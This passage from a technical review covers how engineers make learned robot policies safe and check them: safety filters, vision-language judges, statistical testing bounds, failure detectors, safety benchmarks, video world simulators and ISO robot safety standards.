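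*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes a method that uses human feedback to train a classifier for unsafe states. When the classifier detects an unsafe state, a policy learned from human demonstrations takes control.

The newer systems mostly avoid the risks of exploring on a real robot. SafeVLA and CBF-RL do their trial and error in simulation, and SafeDojo does it in predicted video. When a robot practises in the real world, as with RECAP, an expert can take over. These methods protect people and equipment during training, but any danger that the simulator or world model leaves out will first appear on the real robot.

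### Vision-language models as judges

Labelling every frame by hand is expensive, so ShieldVLA gives the job to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. The model rates each frame from 0 to 1 on questions such as whether the robot is moving towards an obstacle. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a severity ρ. The software then converts severity into a safety margin:

$$\hat{\ell}=-(a\rho+b)$$

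It chooses a and b so that the margins best match the labels. Each run has one label, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The simulator provided these labels in the experiments, but a person could easily provide them instead.

Tayal and Nambi found that the model's ratings on the wheeled robot only weakly separated safe frames from unsafe ones before contact, when the ratings mattered most. Given one safe and one unsafe frame, the best version rated the unsafe frame as more dangerous about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the original five questions, a smaller model with 2 billion parameters did no better than guessing.

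Replacing the model's ratings with a plain signal that changed only on collision reduced the safety cost from 6.9 to 2.8 on the wheeled robot and from 3.5 to 1.2 on the arm. It also reduced the success rate from 54% to 31% on the wheeled robot and from 45% to 25% on the arm. The ratings therefore made the robot more successful but less safe on those two tasks. In the two home tasks, the ratings lowered the safety cost from 1.6 to 1.4 for navigation and from 7.1 to 5.5 for fetching.

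Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, asked whether a vision–language model gives any warning before a crash. They used CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The agent received a bonus when the image matched descriptions of good driving, and matches with descriptions of danger fed into the Lagrange multiplier.

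The table shows the share of runs whose cost was more than four times the limit.

| Simulated task | Multiplier alone | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, light traffic | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Driving, medium traffic | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Driving, heavy traffic | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Car reaching a goal | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The improvement in heavy traffic had little to do with early warning of danger. In a separate racing task, Tetteh and Fleming checked the scores over the 40 steps before contact, and none rose. They did not run a test for early warning in the driving tasks. The danger score also had almost no effect on the multiplier, partly because the software averaged it over all the episodes in a training round, which would erase the timing of even a perfect warning. Some of the gain may have come from driving less, since 29% of the runs with CLIP in heavy traffic had no cost and almost no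 reward, compared with 5% without it.

CLIP is a much weaker judge than current vision-language models, so this is poor evidence against judges in general. But any judge given only one still image lacks information about speed. A photograph of the cup robot moving slowly towards the person could be identical to one of it approaching too fast to stop. A judge of moving robots needs a short video or the robot's speed readings.

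### Limits stated in words

Vision-language-action models can ignore safety instructions that were absent from their training, so *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives the instructions to a safety filter instead. The filter's critic scores a proposed action using the camera images and a written constraint, so the same movement can be safe under one constraint and unsafe under another. If the action scores too low, the filter samples alternatives and, from those that score as safe, picks the one closest to the original.

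In simulated pick-and-place, wiping and stacking tasks, the filter reduced violations and partly transferred to constraints it had not seen in training. Stating a constraint in a sentence doesn't remove the need for an engineer, because training the critic still requires a function that detects when each constraint is broken. This function is easy to write for a fixed obstacle but hard for a spill or an unstable stack. For the hard cases, Tabbara and colleagues suggest using vision-language models as judges, which have the weaknesses described above.

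Another option is to learn the failure set from labelled images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a classifier to recognise when a robot has knocked over one of two red blocks while lifting a green block from between them. From the classifier's output, the paper's safety filter learned that failure was already unavoidable once the red blocks started to tip.

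A sentence such as "keep away from my shoulder" still doesn't specify a distance, so the distance has to come from another source. The stop and the preference in the earlier example made 20 cm the most likely minimum for the person in the chair. An engineer could put that number into the braking rule, as h = d − 0.20 − v²/2. When the arm is 60 cm away and moving at 0.8 metres a second, the filter would then brake at 0.9 metres per second squared instead of 0.65. If the person's real minimum is 30 cm, the arm is already moving too fast to stop at least that far away without spilling, but the filter will still classify its state as safe.

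## How is the safety of a learned policy checked?

Engineers check a learned policy by proving that it stays safe in a mathematical model, by estimating how often it causes harm, or by observing it in a set of tests. Kim and colleagues call these formal, statistical and empirical evidence. They found that most work on safety during execution offers only empirical evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show for the cup robot | What undermines it on a real robot |
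|---|---|---|
| Formal | The arm can never touch the person if the model is right | Camera delays, undetected people, surfaces stiffer than the model assumes |
| Statistical | With 95% confidence, the arm touches someone on fewer than 1 trip in 100 | New surroundings, an updated policy, trips that are not independent |
| Empirical | The arm touched nobody in these test scenes | Any situation that the scenes left out |

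High success rates, such as RECAP's, do not belong in any of these rows unless the researchers also measured harm.

### What a proof covers

A proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, including those nobody has tested. For the cup robot, an engineer can prove that the braking filter keeps the arm from touching the person. The proof assumes accurate measurements of distance and speed, brakes that can slow the arm at 1 metre per second squared, and a person who stays still. It holds whatever actions the neural network proposes, because the filter can override any of them.

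The first assumption fails when the robot relies on cameras. If the software takes a tenth of a second to process an image, an arm moving towards a person at 0.8 metres a second is 8 cm closer than the software calculates. The engineer can subtract 8 cm from every measured distance, and the proof then holds as long as the delay never exceeds a tenth of a second. But no margin helps if the software misses the person or picks the wrong obstacle, as AEGIS sometimes did.

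Safety is even harder to check when a robot touches things. According to Kim and colleagues, methods that guarantee a force limit often rely on simplified models of contact. Suppose an engineer proves that a gripper never pushes more than 5 mm past the point of contact, and assumes that whatever it touches gives way by 1 mm per newton. Under that assumption, the force is at most 5 newtons, but pushing 5 mm into a surface ten times as stiff produces 50 newtons.

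Some proofs cover only the plan. Software can verify that a robot will clear the table before putting down the cup, but this doesn't show that the robot will carry out either step without hitting someone.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Testing requires no model of the brakes or the person, but it takes many runs. If each run independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

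$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 30 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. A policy that hurt someone on nearly one trip in ten would still have a 5% chance of passing a 30-trip test.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on harm per run | Robot time at 20 seconds a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17 hours |
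| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 7 days |

The times exclude refilling the cup and resetting the scene. If one of the runs causes harm, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,400 runs instead of 30,000. If the developer then retrains the policy, the old runs no longer show how safe the deployed robot will be.

A rate of 1 incident in 10,000 trips may also be too high, because a thousand robots making 20 trips a day each would cause two incidents a day on average.

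When some runs are unsafe, a confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. Suppose people judge 26 runs out of 30 to be safe, which is 87%, the same rate as PreSa's at the simulated intersection. The exact 95% interval for the true rate is 69% to 96%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of 26 or more safe runs would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the chance of 26 or fewer would also be 2.5%. So the true share of unsafe runs could be from about 1 in 26 to nearly 1 in 3.

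Even this interval is valid only if the 30 runs are independent and the judgements are correct. If three people each judged the same ten runs, there would be 30 judgements but evidence about the robot from only ten runs.

### From subtasks to whole tasks

Developers often test the parts of a long task separately. If a task has 20 subtasks and each is safe 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task is safe with probability

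$$0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$$

For the whole task to be 99% safe, each of its 20 subtasks would have to be safe about 99.95% of the time. Showing this would take about 6,000 trials of each subtask without a safety failure. About 300 such runs of the whole task would be enough to support the 99% claim.

Whole-task tests also avoid assuming that problems in different subtasks are independent, which is often wrong. For example, a loose grip on the cup makes a spill more likely in every later subtask. If each of 20 subtasks is unsafe in 1% of runs, the share of runs with at least one problem could be anywhere from 1%, if all the problems occur in the same runs, to 20%, if no two occur in the same run.

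### Warnings from inside the policy

Another way to check a policy is to monitor each run for signs of failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that uses a VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before it produces an action. When a VLA was failing, these features tended to fall in the same region across different tasks.

A small neural network computes a failure score from the features at every step. It learns from whole runs labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond. An alarm can make the robot stop, back up or ask for help.

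The researchers tested the detector on tasks it had not been trained on. In simulation, the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On tasks it had been trained on, the figure was about 81%.

These labels record only task success, so the detector learns to treat an unsafe success as normal. A team that wanted warnings of harm would have to train it on safety labels.

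The alarm also has to come early enough. If it sounds 0.3 seconds before contact and the arm is moving at 0.8 metres a second, the arm is 24 cm away, but it needs 32 cm to stop without spilling the coffee.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score is useful only with a threshold, and *conformal prediction* is a way to choose one with a known false-alarm rate. Suppose the score lies between 0 and 1, and the engineer will accept false alarms on 10% of successful runs. A simple version of the method has four steps:

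1. Average the scores from some successful runs at each step t. This gives a curve, μₜ.
2. Take 19 other successful runs and record how far each one rises above the curve at its highest point relative to it.
3. Sort these 19 numbers and take the 18th smallest, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose it is 0.22.
4. Sound the alarm whenever the score exceeds μₜ + 0.22. If the average score at step 400 is 0.15, the threshold there is 0.37.

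The guarantee holds if the next successful run is *exchangeable* with the 19, which means that all 20 could have come in any order with equal probability. The new run's highest rise above the curve is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, so the run finishes without an alarm at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee covers only successful runs. A detector that never sounded an alarm would satisfy it perfectly and miss every failure.

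When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is only 10%. Suppose 50 runs in 1,000 fail and the detector catches 40 of them. It also raises false alarms on 95 of the 950 successful runs, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are real. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, where α is the chosen false-alarm rate. This is easy to misread as the probability that an alarm is right.

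#### Dependence between steps

If each of the 19 calibration runs lasts 1,000 steps, they contain 19,000 steps in total, but neighbouring steps are nearly identical. An engineer who ignored this might pool all the steps and choose a threshold that 99% of them stay below. Successful runs would then still average ten steps above the threshold, each triggering an alarm.

Using one number per run solves this problem, but it leaves only 19 data points. A false-alarm rate of 1% would need at least 99 calibration runs. The runs can also depend on each other, for example if the engineer recorded them all on one afternoon with the same cup, lighting and person in the chair.

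#### Changed conditions

The guarantee no longer applies if the robot moves to a different kitchen, because new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) measured the effect on a real robot arm with two VLAs, π0 and π0-FAST, under new objects, new tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions. It scored the detectors by F1, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are right.

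| Detector | F1 with π0 | F1 with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Most of these runs failed, so a detector that always predicts failure scores well, although a robot using it would never finish anything. SAFE scored lower than this detector with both VLAs, which is still a bad sign.

SAFECAST, the team's partial remedy, alters the scenes and rewords the instructions, runs the VLA again, and adds these runs to the data for training the detector and setting its threshold. This helped with both VLAs, but it can prepare a detector only for the kinds of change that somebody thought to include.

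### Checking an action before the robot takes it

A detector like SAFE can react only once a run is already going wrong. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a system that checks each chunk of actions before the robot carries it out. A compact video model predicts what the cameras would show, and a second network classifies whether the predicted view looks hazardous. If it does, the robot makes a short retreat instead.

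The share of hazardous trials fell from 27.0% to 10.8%, with no drop in task success. This is more direct evidence of safety than SAFE's results because the system learned from examples of hazards. However, a rate of 10.8% would still be far too high for work beside a person.

The risk network had a balanced accuracy of 92.1%, which is the average of its accuracy on hazardous examples and its accuracy on safe ones. If it is equally accurate on both and 10 chunks in 1,000 are hazardous, it would catch about nine of the hazardous chunks and reject about 78 safe ones. False alarms that cause only a short retreat may be tolerable, but ones that make the robot stop or call for help would soon annoy its owner.

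### How benchmarks score safety

Most manipulation benchmarks still report whether the robot finished its task. Newer ones separate safe successes from unsafe ones, as the SafeDojo tests did.

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, also divide failures into safe and unsafe ones. Their benchmark has 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot pans, fragile objects and narrow gaps. The software records violations, counts the steps the robot spends too close to a violation, and adds up a cost that grows as the margin shrinks. It also checks whether the robot does things in the right order, such as opening a container before putting something in.

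Suppose an engineer scored the cup robot's three runs this way, counting less than 1 cm from the person as a violation and 1 to 10 cm as the warning zone.

| Run | Outcome | Steps in the warning zone or closer |
|---|---|---|
| Brush | Unsafe success | 45 |
| Slow near-misses | Safe success | 300 |
| Fast pass | Safe success | 0 |

The exposure count includes near-misses, which a collision test would miss. But the fast pass still gets a perfect score because the size of the warning zone does not depend on speed. Scoring the gap left after braking would detect the fast pass.

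Lyu and colleagues found that even the strongest VLA they tested often completed tasks unsafely. Weaker models tended to fail dangerously rather than cautiously. Changes to the layout or the camera images reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did.

Some hazards are present before the robot moves or remain after it finishes. *SafeStage* (2026) scores these separately from hazards that arise during the task. It tests four VLA-type policies with an ordinary instruction, a general reminder to be safe, and a warning about the specific hazard, to see whether wording alone can prevent violations.

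Recoverability gets less attention. A robot that freezes with hot coffee 15 cm above someone's lap could count as a safe failure, even though someone still has to move the cup away. Kim and colleagues note that studies of recovery usually report how often the robot reaches its goal after a correction. That figure doesn't measure violations along the way or how long the recovery took.

#### Success and collisions in warehouses

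General-purpose models that aren't VLAs show a similar gap between success and safety. *IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on driving through 24 simulated warehouses with moving workers and forklifts. The table shows some results from the benchmark's current version, which counts a forward move as a collision if the agent covers less than 95% of the distance it was told to move.

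| Agent | Reached the goal | Forward moves with a collision | Frames with a near-collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner with a full map | 100% | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 73.6% | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 59.4% | 4.9% | 13.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 51.0% | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 20.8% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 19.8% | 46.6% | 52.4% |

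GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest collision rate in the table but reached the goal only about a fifth of the time, and the planner that always reached the goal still collided. A rate per move can also make collisions look rare, but at 4.9%, a drive with 40 forward moves would average about two.

The reinforcement-learning policy did worse in warehouses it had not been trained in. On the same routes in six warehouses, it reached the goal 66.7% of the time if its training had included those buildings and 41.7% if it had not. Its collision rates were 19.0% and 25.5%, respectively. Testing only in familiar buildings would therefore have underestimated the collision rate in new ones.

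### Testing in predicted video

Testing a real robot in dangerous situations can hurt someone, and building those situations in an ordinary simulator takes a lot of work. In 2025 researchers began testing policies inside video world models instead. *WorldGym* (2025), an early example, used one video model for many tasks and a vision-language model to judge whether the robot had succeeded.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo to robot data. The model receives the robot's planned poses and images from four cameras, and predicts the next images. The policy responds to those images with new actions, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but predicted lower success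 rates than the robots achieved.

They also used it to search for dangerous behaviour. An image editor added hazards to photographs of real scenes, and the policy then acted in the edited scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way to the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

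This is a good use of an imperfect simulator, because a team can confirm each discovery with a careful real test. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the video model simulates contact and small objects poorly and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere. Eight seconds also covers less than half of the cup robot's trip.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) designed a faster video model for longer runs and reported a correlation of 0.989 with real-world evaluations. A high correlation means that the simulator can be used to tell better policies from worse ones, but its predicted rates may still be wrong. If it predicted success rates of 45%, 40% and 30% for policies that achieve 90%, 80% and 60%, the correlation would be 1. Such a simulator is adequate for choosing between policies, but deciding whether a robot may work beside a person requires the actual rate of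 harm. A simulator that halved that rate would be dangerous.

### What the standards require

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation for a particular job. Part 1 includes requirements for emergency stops, speed monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. For work near people, it also covers monitoring the robot's speed and distance from them, and limiting its power and force. The revision added cybersecurity requirements and a method for measuring the maximum force of some robots.

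The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because ISO holds that only an application can be validated as collaborative. The same arm might be acceptable beside a person when carrying a paper cup but not when carrying a knife.

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult. The standard excludes service robots and household products, so it doesn't cover the kitchen robot.

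Robots that balance actively, such as two-legged humanoids, also need separate rules, because cutting the power can make them fall over. ISO noted when it proposed a new standard that its existing ones for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover this hazard. In June 2026 the new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft at the start of its consultation, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It too covers only industrial workplaces. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European version that began in January 2026.

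### Why learned policies fit these rules poorly

With a fixed program, the company that installs a robot can run the whole job, measure the force and stopping distance at each dangerous point, and approve the result. The robot then repeats the same movements until someone changes the program.

A learned policy may take a different path on every run. A new instruction can amount to a new application, and nobody can validate every instruction an owner might give. An update to the policy can change all the robot's movements at once, even if the hardware stays the same. None of the main changes that ISO lists for the 2025 revision of Part 1 concerns learned policies.

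One answer is to leave the policy uncertified and put the safety functions outside it. An ordinary safety controller can limit speed, distance and force whatever the policy outputs, and engineers can test that controller in the usual way. This seems the most practical approach for collisions. It doesn't prevent harm that occurs within those limits, such as a robot handing someone a cup of drain cleaner. A humanoid also still needs a safe way to stop.

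Kim and colleagues recommend borrowing the *assurance case* from other safety-critical fields. This is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and states the conditions under which it applies. For the cup robot, it would specify the arm, gripper, cameras, policy version, types of cup and distance from people. If any of these changed, the team would have to check which claims still held.

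Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that their use of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

China is planning standards specifically for humanoid robots. A draft guideline from its industry ministry calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing capabilities and rules on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December 2026 the ministry also proposed mandatory national standards, according to 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). One would cover ethical design and require users to confirm intimate physical contact before it happens, and eight others would cover areas including mechanical and electrical safety. The ministry is taking comments on the plans until 9 December.
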